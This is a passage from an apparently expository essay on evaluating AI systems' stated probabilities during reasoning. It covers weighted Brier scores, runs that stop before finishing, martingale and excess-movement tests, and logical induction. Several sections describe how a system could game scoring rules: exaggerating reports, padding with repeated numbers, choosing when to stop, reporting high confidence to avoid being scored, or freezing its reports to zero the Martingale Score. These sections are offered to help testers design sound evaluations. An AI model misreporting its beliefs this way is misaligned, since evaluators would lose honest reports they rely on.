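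The statistician Philip Dawid set out the general approach in 1984 and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". He proposed judging forecasters by the forecasts they actually issued, in order, each made with the information available at the time. Usually a new outcome follows each forecast, as when someone forecasts rain every day, but Raghu and colleagues point out that the reports in a trace all concern the same outcome. Fifty reports on the bill are therefore scored against only one outcome, so a tester needs many questions to compare two systems.

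Showing that one forecaster is better than another can take thousands of forecasts. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compared forecasts for 25,165 baseball games from the website FiveThirtyEight with forecasts from betting odds. The odds were better, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. Their method lets a tester check the running result after every game and stop at any time without invalidating the statistics.

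The proof also assumes that a report doesn't affect what happens next, but the reason for scoring early reports was that people act on them. Suppose an agent reports 0.2, a human takes over and the task succeeds. The 0.2 may have been a good estimate of the agent's own chances, but it gets a Brier score of 0.64. A tester can avoid this problem by collecting reports without acting on them, but a company that scores its agents in live use can't.

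If a model hides reasonable doubts, it will score worse on average, because some of the alternatives it ignores will be right. Scoring the reasoning should therefore not teach a model to avoid considering Pericles, which was the worry of those who support final-report scoring, even though the dip in confidence lowers the model's score on that question.

### Averaging the reports instead of the scores

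A scorer might instead average the reports and score the result once. Suppose a system believes 0.5 at its first checkpoint and 0.9 at its second. Honest reports average 0.70, and the system's expected Brier score, given its current belief, is (0.70 − 0.9)² + 0.09 = 0.130. If the system exaggerates its second report to 1.0, the average rises to 0.75 and the expected score improves to 0.1125. Exaggerating helps because the early 0.5 pulls the average below the system's current belief.

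Exaggerating the second report no longer helps when the scorer averages the scores. The first report contributes the same amount whatever the second one is, and exaggerating the second worsens its expected score from 0.09 to 0.10.

Some researchers score the lowest report in a trace, which also rewards dishonesty. In Raghu and colleagues' example, a system starts at 0.5 and moves to either 0.7 or 0.3. If it falsely opens with 1.0, its final belief is always the lowest report and so is the one scored. When that belief is 0.7, the false opening improves its expected Brier score by 0.04.

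### Choosing the weights

The proof works for any positive weights, so the scorer has to choose them on other grounds. By default, Raghu and colleagues use linearly declining weights (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three checkpoints). Early reports count more because an early error can affect an agent's later actions and its opportunities to recover.

| Weights on the three reports | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Better system |
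|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (final report only) | 0.01 | 0.04 | A |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.04 | B |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.18 | 0.04 | B |

If the first two reports share the remaining weight equally, the final report must carry about 85% of the total for A to score as well as B.

A natural way to weight each report is by how likely someone is to rely on it. *exploring metaculus community predictions*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets an equally weighted average as the expected score for a reader who looks at a randomly chosen moment. Unequal weights can represent unequal chances, so that the weighted sum is the expected score of the number the user gets. If people nearly always wait for a chatbot's answer, almost all the weight belongs on the final report. If a supervisor might interrupt an agent at any step, the weights should be more even, with extra weight on the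 steps where a bad number would do the most damage.

By this standard, front-loaded weights are hard to justify for most reasoning models, since few people see the first report. These weights also favour quick systems over slow ones, because an honest system can improve its expected first score only by knowing more at the start. Whether this is unfair depends on how much the user cares about speed.

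Unequal weights also make it harder to decompose the Brier score into calibration and resolution. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) addresses this problem for tournaments in which people update their forecasts over time.

### Tests on one agent

Raghu and colleagues tested their score on four benchmarks, using one model, Gemma 4 31B, in one agent harness (the program that passes observations to the model and carries out the actions it chooses). At every step the agent took, they recorded the model's stated confidence and four other measures based on the probabilities of the words it wrote. For comparison, they also scored a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate.

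Of 278 runs on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, 201 ended with a clear outcome, and 44% of those succeeded. But the model's stated confidence was usually close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. To recalibrate it, Raghu and colleagues fitted a curve relating stated confidence to actual success on half the runs, applied it to the other half, and then swapped the halves. The recalibration turned 0.90 into 0.33, 0.95 into 0.34 and 1.00 into 0.47.

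| Forecast on Tau2-Bench | AUROC | Log-based score (higher is better) | Brier-based score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.623 | −6.35 | 0.543 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.611 | −0.68 | 0.243 |
| Constant success rate | 0.500 | −0.69 | 0.247 |

AUROC moved by only about 0.01, well within chance, because the recalibration hardly changed the ranking of the runs. The log-based score improved by 5.67 nats, the unit for scores that use natural logarithms. Someone who looked only at AUROC would have thought the two sets of numbers were equally good, even though one set put the chance of success at 90% or higher on tasks that failed more often than not.

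The improvement of 5.67 is partly due to the choice of margin. Because the log score has no lower limit, the scorer has to keep reports slightly away from 0 and 1. Raghu and colleagues use a margin of one in a million, so a wrong claim of certainty scores −13.8. A wider margin would have made the improvement much smaller. The Brier-based score, which needs no margin, also improved a great deal. On that score, the recalibrated confidence beat the constant forecast by only 0.004, which shows that the model's confidence carried little information about its chances of success.

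On the same benchmark, the model's last stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.536, little better than guessing, while its average stated confidence over the run had 0.628. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, the last stated confidence did better than the average, with 0.752 against 0.717. The Tau2-Bench difference could be due to chance, since there were only 201 runs, and tests on one model in one harness can't show which pattern is more common.

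### Runs that never finish

A forecast about whether a bill will pass can be scored even if the system never finishes reasoning about it. But if an agent forecasts its own success at a task and then reaches a step limit, there may be no outcome to score the forecast against. A tester who drops such runs may be removing the hardest tasks.

This happened often on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 of the 500 runs, which ended because the model produced output that the harness couldn't read. Of the other 308, 163 finished and 145 reached the limit of 30 steps. The finished runs took about 10 steps on average, which suggests that their tasks were easier. The model's average confidence differed by less than 0.01 between the two groups, so it did not reflect this apparent difference in difficulty.

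A tester can score a stopped run by letting the agent continue many times from the stopping point to estimate its chance of success, then scoring each report against that chance. If the chance is 0.3, a report of 0.4 gets 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.22. Raghu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is still the best policy under this method, at least for reports made before the stop.

For their main WebShop result, they used a method that took less work and counted every stopped run as a failure. The log-based score for the recalibrated confidence was −0.816 on the finished runs alone and −0.657 on all 308 runs, an improvement of 0.159 nats. The score improved because the recalibrated confidence was low, and a low report scores well on a run that counts as a failure, even though the agent had done no better. The improvement implies that the stopped runs averaged about −0.48, the score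 that a constant report of 0.38 would get. Another measure, which averaged above 0.5, scored 2.07 nats worse when they included the same runs.

If stopped runs count as failures, the agent's best report is the probability that it will succeed within the limit, rather than the probability that it would eventually succeed. Many users care more about success within the limit, so a tester could ask for that probability from the start.

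*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) describes a similar method for flood forecasts that run for seven days, after which the river may still be below flood level. One of its scores takes the forecast probability that the river has flooded by each moment up to the limit, and adds up the Brier scores. The tester can calculate all of these without knowing what happens after the seventh day.

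A tester who estimates a stopped run's chance of eventual success has to assume that the stop adds no evidence about that chance beyond everything the agent did up to that point. A limit of 30 steps, fixed in advance, plausibly meets this condition, but a monitor that shuts down hopeless-looking runs doesn't.

Unreadable output doesn't meet that condition either, because it suggests that the agent was struggling, so Raghu and colleagues excluded those 192 runs. Their decision is mathematically sound, but it leaves out 38% of the runs, and a customer whose shopping agent crashed would call that a failure. If the tester asks whether the agent will complete the task within the limit, she can keep the crashed runs and count them as failures.

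### When the system decides how long to think

A step limit is set externally, but a reasoning system often decides when to stop. If it can also decide how many reports go into its average, it can improve its score by repeating its last report. Suppose A reaches 0.90 at its third checkpoint and then repeats it seven times. Its average Brier score falls from 0.14 to 0.049, although its belief hasn't changed. Front-loaded weights reduce this effect but don't remove it. Raghu and colleagues recalculate their weights for the length of each run, so the seven repeats would improve A's score from 0.18 to 0.078.

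A can gain from this without knowing that the bill will pass. If it believes its 0.90 report, it expects an average score of 0.173 when it stops after three reports and 0.115 when it repeats the last one seven more times. The repeats give the earlier, less certain reports less weight in the average.

A system that chooses when to stop can even improve its expected score by misreporting its belief. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and expects its reasoning to take it to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. If it reaches 0.9, it keeps checking and makes ten reports in all, but if it reaches 0.1, it stops after two. With equal weights, the first report counts for a tenth of the score in runs that reach 0.9 and half of it in runs that reach 0.1. The system therefore gets its best expected score by shifting its first report toward 0.1, to 0.23 instead of 0.5. Raghu and colleagues' proof doesn't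 rule this out, because it covers only runs of a fixed length with fixed weights.

Metaculus faced the same problem with questions that can resolve early. Its example is "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which could resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only in 2030. If the site averaged scores over only the days the question was open, early forecasts would count for more whenever the answer was yes. Forecasters could then gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole scheduled period and gives everyone a score of zero for the days after an early resolution, so that each day has the same weight whatever the outcome.

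GJ Open describes no such adjustment. It generally closes this kind of question when the event happens and averages over the days a forecast was standing, so its scores seem open to the same exaggeration. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, require that weights depend only on circumstances known when the forecaster makes the forecast, which would prevent the exaggeration.

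One remedy for padding is to take reports at fixed token counts, such as every thousand tokens (the word fragments a model writes in). Repeating a number then doesn't by itself add reports. But the system could still write filler to reach more checkpoints, and a run that ends early would still have fewer reports.

The tester can prevent this by also fixing the number of checkpoints and carrying the last report forward to the remaining ones, as both forecasting sites do with a standing forecast. With ten checkpoints, A gets 0.049 whether it repeats its third report seven times or stops after giving it. Honest reporting is again the best strategy, because the weights no longer depend on when the system stops, and a system that has stopped thinking still believes its last report.

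But the number of checkpoints now affects the ranking. B scores 0.04 however many there are. With equal weights, A scores 0.14 with three checkpoints, matches B at thirteen and scores 0.014 with a hundred. By choosing this number, the tester in effect decides how long people will rely on the finished answer compared with how long they wait for it. If they will rely on it for much longer than they wait, this method gives nearly the same result as scoring the final report.

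Another remedy is for the tester to limit the length of each run, either by setting it herself or by drawing it at random with odds fixed in advance. With a random draw, she needs to score only the report standing when the run is stopped. Any report might be the one that counts, so the system should make all of them honest, and the weights are now the actual chances of interruption. If the system finishes before the drawn stopping point, its last report is scored. This method is the closest match to the situation that motivated scoring every report, but it gives only one score per run, so the tester needs more runs for the same precision.

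The draw also has to be independent of the reports. If a supervisor interrupts and scores a system whenever its reported confidence drops, the system can avoid being scored at a bad moment by reporting high confidence.

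## Testing whether changes of belief were predictable

Every score described so far needs an outcome. A tester has to wait until March to score A and B on the bill, and a question of value, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, may never get an answer that everyone accepts. A tester can look for predictable changes across many traces without knowing any outcomes.

Suppose A starts at 0.50 on one bill after another and nearly always ends near 0.90. Anyone who has read a few of these traces can predict where the next one will end. A could predict it too, in which case it should start at 0.90, because a belief should already reflect any change that can be foreseen. The tester can detect the problem without knowing how many of the bills passed, because 0.50 and 0.90 can't both be good estimates for the same set of bills.

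### The martingale property

Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A Bayesian's belief at checkpoint t is the average value of y given everything it knows at that point, or pₜ = E[y | Iₜ], where Iₜ stands for what it knows. At the next checkpoint it may know more, and its belief will be E[y | Iₜ₊₁]. Its best guess now about that later belief is

E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[y | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[y | Iₜ] = pₜ.

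The middle step is the law of iterated expectations, which applies as long as the system forgets nothing between checkpoints. Under this law, the average of the system's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one, equals its current estimate. This is called the martingale property.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019; journal version 2021) give an example with two fair coins. Someone who wants to know whether both coins will land heads starts with a probability of 0.25. The first toss moves her to 0.50 or 0 with equal chances, and these average 0.25. If she reaches 0.50, the second toss moves her to 1 or 0, which average 0.50.

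The property concerns the average change, so a rise can still be much more likely than a fall. Another of their examples is a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. If he has two days left and a 10% chance of a gaffe on each, his chance of winning is 0.81. Tomorrow an observer's belief has a 90% chance of rising to 0.90 and a 10% chance of dropping to zero, so the average is still 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. A run of small rises in one trace is therefore no sign of bias.

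The tester also has to choose the proposition before the trace begins, because the probability a system assigns to its final answer tends to rise during reasoning, even if the system is a perfect Bayesian. In the coin example, every trace that ends at 1 has risen from its starting probability.

An ideal Bayesian changes its beliefs only when it learns something new, so it is less clear whether the property applies to a system that has only been thinking. The tests below assume that it does.

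### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin turn the property into a test by comparing two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in belief over a trace. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. It is also the Brier score an honest forecaster expects. They show that a Bayesian's expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty, so beliefs that keep changing should, on average, also become more certain.

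The proof takes a few lines. Consider one step from a belief p to a belief q. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Before the step, the forecaster knows p but not q. By the martingale property, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole trace. The result holds for any kind of evidence, whether it arrives early or late.

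In the coin example, the movement is 5/16 if the first coin lands heads and 1/16 if it lands tails, so it averages 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, also 3/16, and always falls to zero, so the average movement equals the reduction in uncertainty.

The difference between movement and the reduction in uncertainty is the *excess movement*. For A and B it works out as follows.

| Step | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
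|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A, 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| A, whole trace | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| B, whole trace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's uncertainty fell by more than its movement, while for B the two quantities are equal. But a Bayesian's movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average, so one trace proves nothing about either system. Augenblick and Rabin describe a Bayesian who starts at 0.50 and gets two clues, each of which points the right way three times in four. The clues agree five times in eight. Her belief then goes from 0.50 to 0.75 to 0.90, or from 0.50 to 0.25 to 0.10, with a movement of 0.085 and a reduction of 0.16, which is very close to A's trace. The other three times in eight, the clues conflict and she ends back at 0.50, with a movement of 0.125 and no reduction. Both quantities average 0.10, as they should. A may have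 come across two considerations that agreed, and B may have had nothing to learn.

A single trace can be strong evidence against a system only if the stated belief moves a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin report a proof that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of moving more than about 2.07 in total. A system would reach that total by swinging between 0.3 and 0.7 thirteen times. There is no similar limit for moving too little, as A's trace does. If the politician has a tiny risk of a gaffe every day for months, an observer's belief can rise slowly from 0.5 to 1 with almost no total movement. For tests on many traces, their rule of thumb is a total movement of at least 3, which thirty traces like A's would provide.

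The test can miss predictable changes that start from 0.5, which matters for reasoning systems because their first stated belief may well be 0.5. The factor (2p − 1) is zero there, so a step from 0.5 contributes no excess movement, whatever its size. A system that went from 0.50 to 0.75 on every question would pass, even though its changes would be completely predictable.

However, letting a system choose when to stop distorts this test much less than it distorted averaged scores. If A repeats its last report seven times, its movement stays at 0.10 and its reduction in uncertainty at 0.16. A Bayesian also can't create excess movement by stopping when it is confident, because the excess at each step still averages zero.

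### Forecasters, a baseball model and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to about 593,000 reports by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who changed their beliefs a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests that the movement came from a personal habit rather than a run of surprising news.

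Augenblick and Rabin also tested a model from the website FanGraphs that updates its estimate of each baseball team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, its estimates moved about 7% too little. They also tested prices on the betting exchange Betfair, after removing rapid back-and-forth changes that looked like trading noise. Those prices moved only 5% too much.

Two common errors, overreacting to new evidence and forgetting what one knew before, lead to too much movement. Two others, underreacting to new evidence and giving too much weight to one's earlier belief, generally lead to too little. In simulations with 30 traces, the test detected moderate overweighting of earlier beliefs 76% of the time. The best of the rival tests, which look for links between one change and the next, detected it 43% of the time. But the test almost never detected a forecaster who updated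 correctly from a wrong starting belief.

One person can also change their beliefs too much at some times and too little at others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, had 500 people start from even odds and see one clue of known reliability. People changed their beliefs too little when the clue was right at least two-thirds of the time, and too much when it was right less than 60% of the time. They treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were.

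The same pattern appeared in the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Months before an option expired, the beliefs implied by its price moved back and forth while uncertainty hardly fell. In the last two weeks, they moved too little or about the right amount. Too much movement early in a reasoning trace can likewise cancel out too little movement later when a tester adds up the whole trace, so it is safer to look at early and late steps separately.

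### The Martingale Score

For language models, He and colleagues use a simpler statistic. They take each belief in a trace, together with the change that followed it, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + M × earlier belief.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, the average change is zero at every starting belief, so the line is flat and M is zero. With a slope of 0.1, the average change is 0.06 higher for a belief of 0.8 than for a belief of 0.2. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

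The slope, M, and the excess movement are closely related. If the fitted line crosses zero at a belief of 0.5, the excess movement per step equals −2M times the average squared distance of the earlier beliefs from 0.5. A positive slope then goes with too little movement and a negative slope with too much.

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. They used three sets of questions. The first consisted of forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a firmly held opinion and invite others to argue against it. In the third, the model had to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given the abstract and the reviews on the site OpenReview.

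Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated with a copy of itself. It was told to defend its existing belief, told to be critical of it, or given no particular instruction. As before, a judge model identified the beliefs from the text.

| Questions | Mean slope, chain of thought | Positive slopes, chain of thought | Positive slopes, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
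| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| OpenReview | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The three exceptions all came from paper reviews in which the model was told to defend its existing belief, which is odd because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment. Telling a model to be critical made little difference. The average slope was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

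Each slope describes a single step of reasoning, so even a small slope can add up over many steps. If the same slope applied at every step, a belief that started 0.10 above the point where the average change is zero would be 0.14 above that point after ten steps in forecasting, and 0.27 above it on r/ChangeMyView. The slope also depends on how finely the text is divided into steps. A model that adds steps in which its stated belief doesn't change will get a slope closer to zero without reasoning any better.

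Debate seems to help with forecasting, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. On paper reviews, though, every debate slope was positive, and several were larger than the corresponding chain-of-thought slopes. Debate may reduce entrenchment only on questions with factual answers.

He and colleagues also compared entrenchment with accuracy, and found that combinations of model, instruction and method with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. A system that says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25. For chain of thought on forecasting, the fitted line gives a score slightly better than that at a slope of zero, and slightly worse at a slope of only 0.04.

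Several things weaken this evidence. The comparison uses the absolute size of the slope, so it links worse scores with predictable changes in either direction, not specifically with entrenchment. Each point is a whole combination rather than a single question, so there are few points to compare. He and colleagues adjusted for the model and the instruction, but another factor could still make a combination both predictable and inaccurate. They did not find the link within the paper reviews, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the truth.

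The results may not carry over to current systems either. He et al. say they did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The one such model in their set, DeepSeek R1, was significantly less entrenched than the rest, and its changes of belief were more likely to go towards the truth. One early example is not enough to tell whether the training was the reason.

### Overreaction when new data arrive

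In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both tests and found the opposite error. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, problems in chemistry and biology. In one, the model had to find the best recipe for a reaction out of 1,728 combinations of ingredients, concentrations and temperatures. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a batch of experiments and then saw the results. After each round, a judge model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly the tested model believed that each ingredient belonged in the best recipe.

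The slopes were negative and the excess movement was positive at every step, so the models gave the latest results too much weight. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones did. The pattern was the same when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemical names with neutral labels and when they hid that the problem was about chemistry, so prior knowledge of the subject can't be the whole explanation.

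A negative slope can also come from nothing more than bad measurement. Suppose a system's true beliefs are 0.3 on half the questions and 0.7 on the other half, and they never change. A judge reads them with an error of 0.1, up or down at random, each time. When the judge happens to read too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and when it reads too low, the next will probably be higher. High readings thus tend to precede falls. For a system whose true beliefs obey the martingale property, the measured slope tends towards

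−σ² / (V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the error. Here that is −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2. A tester would accuse a perfectly steady system of severe overreaction. Excess movement has the same fault, since the error adds 2σ², or 0.02, to every step.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using a third reading. They replace the usual formula with

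(covariance of the change with the previous reading) / (covariance of the current reading with the previous reading).

The error in the previous reading appears in neither the current reading nor the change that follows it, so it no longer drags the slope down. To check this, they simulated a rational agent in 300 runs and added noise to its beliefs. The agent scored −0.0352 before the correction and +0.0021 after it, which was not significantly different from zero. A similar correction took its excess movement from 0.0241 to −0.0013. The overreaction of the five real models remained after correction. (The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 first spotted the problem while looking for bugs, though the fix it proposed was incomplete.)

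Augenblick and Rabin had already worked out how random error affects excess movement, but they were less keen to remove the effect. They suggest that random error large enough to matter may itself be a fault worth detecting. Whether to remove its effect depends on where the error comes from. If a system's own stated probability jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 and back for no reason, the jumps should count against the system because they harm users who rely on it. If the movement appears only because a judge misread a steady argument, it is the judge's error and should not count against the system.

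The correction assumes that the errors in successive readings are independent, and it needs at least three readings in a trace. A and B each have exactly three, so each would give a single data point.

Noise of this kind can't by itself explain the positive slopes He and colleagues found, because it lowers slopes. It reduces the covariance between a reading and the change that follows, and it increases the variance of the readings, which flattens the line further. If their judge's errors were independent, the true slopes were larger than the measured ones. Errors that weren't independent could bias a slope in either direction, for example if the judge read more confidence into later passages whatever they contained.

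The two studies needn't conflict. The models in He and colleagues' study reasoned about material they had from the start, while those in Akke and colleagues' study received new results every round. A model could rely too much on its first impression when it has nothing else to go on, and still overreact to new data. Akke and colleagues' data were also sparse, with at most a hundred experiments to explore as many as 159,129 combinations, and people overreact to weak evidence too. But the studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested the same models both with and without new data, so the arrival of data is only the most obvious explanation.

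### Answering the same question again and again

Earlier research used the martingale property to test whether language models are Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models artificial problems, such as generating random numbers from a simple distribution, that were very different from what people normally use the models for. They found violations of the property and concluded that language models aren't Bayesian in general, according to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

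Kim and colleagues applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly, one answer per line, with its earlier answers in view. Before each new answer, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option. The model's own answers gave it no new information about the question, so the probabilities should have stayed at their starting values on average.

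When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a series of answers to a common-sense question, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce this early drift. One was to add to the prompt a few answers they had collected by asking the model separately. The other was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. Both methods worked on Llama and on a second small model, OLMo-3-7B.

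Beliefs that had settled could still be inaccurate. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked directly. The answer it gave most often over a long repeated run, with no answers supplied in advance, was right on only 50% of questions. With five supplied answers, accuracy returned to 78%, but the Brier score was 0.432, worse than the 0.345 from asking directly. Adding the training lowered the Brier score to 0.330. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian beliefs but doesn't make them accurate.

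Repeating an answer also differs greatly from reasoning towards one. But the experiments do show that a model's probabilities can drift when the only new text it reads is its own output, and a reasoning model constantly reads its own output.

### The same slope from better and worse reasoning

A stated probability that never changes passes these tests, however inaccurate it is. Suppose a system assigns 0.9 to events that happen 10% of the time and 0.1 to events that happen 90% of the time, and never changes either probability. Its slope and excess movement are both zero, but its Brier score is 0.73.

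A system can also fail this test while its reports become more accurate. For example, a system might start cautiously at 0.7 or 0.3 and, after reasoning, move to 0.9 or 0.1 respectively. Its changes are entirely predictable from the first report. A first report 0.4 higher goes with a change 0.4 higher, so the slope is 1, about ten times the average on r/ChangeMyView. Yet if the events happen 90% and 10% of the time, as the final reports state, the expected Brier score falls from 0.13 to 0.09.

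Now suppose the events happen 70% and 30% of the time. The system's first reports were correct, and its reasoning made it overconfident. The reports and the slope are the same as in the previous case, but the Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25.

| System | How often the events happen | Slope | Excess movement | Brier score, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.9 or 0.1 | 10% or 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.73 to 0.73 |
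| Goes from 0.7 to 0.9, or 0.3 to 0.1 | 90% or 10% | 1 | −0.08 | 0.13 to 0.09 |
| Goes from 0.7 to 0.9, or 0.3 to 0.1 | 70% or 30% | 1 | −0.08 | 0.21 to 0.25 |
| Reports only its latest clue | 50% overall | −0.75 | 0.09 | 0.19 to 0.19 |

The last row adapts a case that Augenblick and Rabin use to separate their test from calibration. The system receives a series of clues, each correct three times in four, and forgets all but the most recent. It reports 0.75 or 0.25, depending on which way that clue points. Three quarters of its 0.75 reports come true, so it is perfectly calibrated at every checkpoint. But after a report of 0.75, its next report averages only 0.56, so an observer can predict the drop. The test has detected a real flaw, since a system that remembered its clues would get a much better final Brier score.

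The word "entrenchment" is therefore too strong. A positive slope shows that the first and last reports are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. In the second row the system should have been more confident at the start, and in the third it should have changed its belief less. The data from He and colleagues may contain both errors, because on the questions with known answers their models' beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average.

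A slope of zero doesn't prove good updating either. If every belief rises by 0.05 at each step, the fitted line is flat and the Martingale Score is zero, but the change is completely predictable. A tester can catch this by also checking the average change. But a Bayesian's changes should be unpredictable from anything it already knows, including the topic, the wording of the question and the direction of its last change, and each test checks only one or two of these.

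He et al. suggest that trainers could use the Martingale Score as a target. It would be a poor target on its own, because the easiest way for a model to reach zero is to stop changing its reports. Kim et al. avoid this problem by training early probabilities to match later ones, but this helps only if the later ones are better, which a trainer has to check against outcomes.

Predictability tests work best alongside outcome scores. They apply to questions that will never resolve, and they can reveal a problem long before the first outcome is known. Once a tester has found a positive slope, even a modest sample of resolved questions can show whether the last or the first reports were closer to the truth, and so whether the system should commit sooner or move less.

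## A standard for reasoners with limited computation

Under standard probability theory, reasoning alone should never change a belief. If one statement implies another, the theory requires the second to be at least as probable as the first. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

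The predictability tests compare a system with a Bayesian who may learn something at each step. That Bayesian would learn nothing from long division, because it already knows the result of every calculation. By this standard, reporting a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a hard arithmetic claim is always a mistake. A useful standard must not penalize a system for calculations it hasn't done yet, but must still detect bias in its reports.

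In 1967, the statistician L. J. Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it (quoted in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*).

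### Hacking and Good

In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking replied that a person's probabilities need only be consistent with the implications she has worked out. For example, until she finds that 83 × 89 = 7,387, she may treat 7,387 as possibly prime.

This seems right, but it permits too much. Someone who has done no work on 7,387 could give it a 0.01 or a 0.9 chance of being prime without breaking any rule. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the theory until someone proves an implication doesn't tell us what probability to assign before then. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that if each person decides which possibilities to consider, it is unclear what would still count as incoherent.

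The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. He later used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through calculation alone. In chess, for example, the rules and the position already determine whether White can force a win, but a player's probability that White will win changes as she looks further ahead.

Good's term implies that such changes are legitimate, but we still need a way to tell good dynamic probabilities from bad ones. For prime numbers, we can calculate what the probabilities should be.

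### Is 7,387 prime?

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number N, about one whole number in every ln N is prime. The natural logarithm of 7,387 is 8.9, so a system that has done no other work should report a probability of about 1/8.9, or 0.11, that 7,387 is prime.

Now suppose the system checks whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number. Of every 30 consecutive whole numbers, 8 pass this check. All the primes near 7,387 are among the numbers that pass, so the chance that such a number is prime is 0.11 × 30/8, or about 0.42. The other 22 numbers in every 30 fail, and the report for them drops to zero. The average report after the check is therefore

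(8/30 × 0.42) + (22/30 × 0) = 0.11,

which is where the system started. The martingale property holds over this class of questions, even though each number was either prime or not all along. The uncertainty comes from not knowing which kind of number the question is about.

The number 7,387 passes, so the report rises to 0.42. To settle the question by trial division, the system has to try every prime up to the square root of 7,387, which is about 86. These are the 23 primes from 2 to 83. The table shows what the system should report along the way, and the Brier score it would expect over all numbers of about this size, including those that have already failed.

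| Primes tried so far | Numbers that pass | Report for a number that passes | Average Brier score over the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.11 | 0.100 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 27% | 0.42 | 0.065 |
| Up to 13 | 19% | 0.59 | 0.047 |
| Up to 79 | 11% | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Up to 83 | 11% | 1 | 0 |

The number 7,387 passes every check except the last, so its trace rises from 0.11 to 0.99 and then drops to zero. Its Brier score gets worse with each correct calculation, going from 0.01 to 0.98, until the final division brings it to zero.

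Yet the report of 0.99 was right for a system that had tried every prime up to 79. Exactly 88 numbers between 7,000 and 7,800 have no prime factor that small, and 87 of them are prime. The exception is 7,387. Anyone who saw only this trace would think that the system had reasoned its way to a false belief. They would need the traces for the other 87 numbers to see that its confidence was justified.

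### Prices that limited traders can't exploit

For most questions, nobody has a formula for the right starting probability. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more general standard called *logical induction*, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices.

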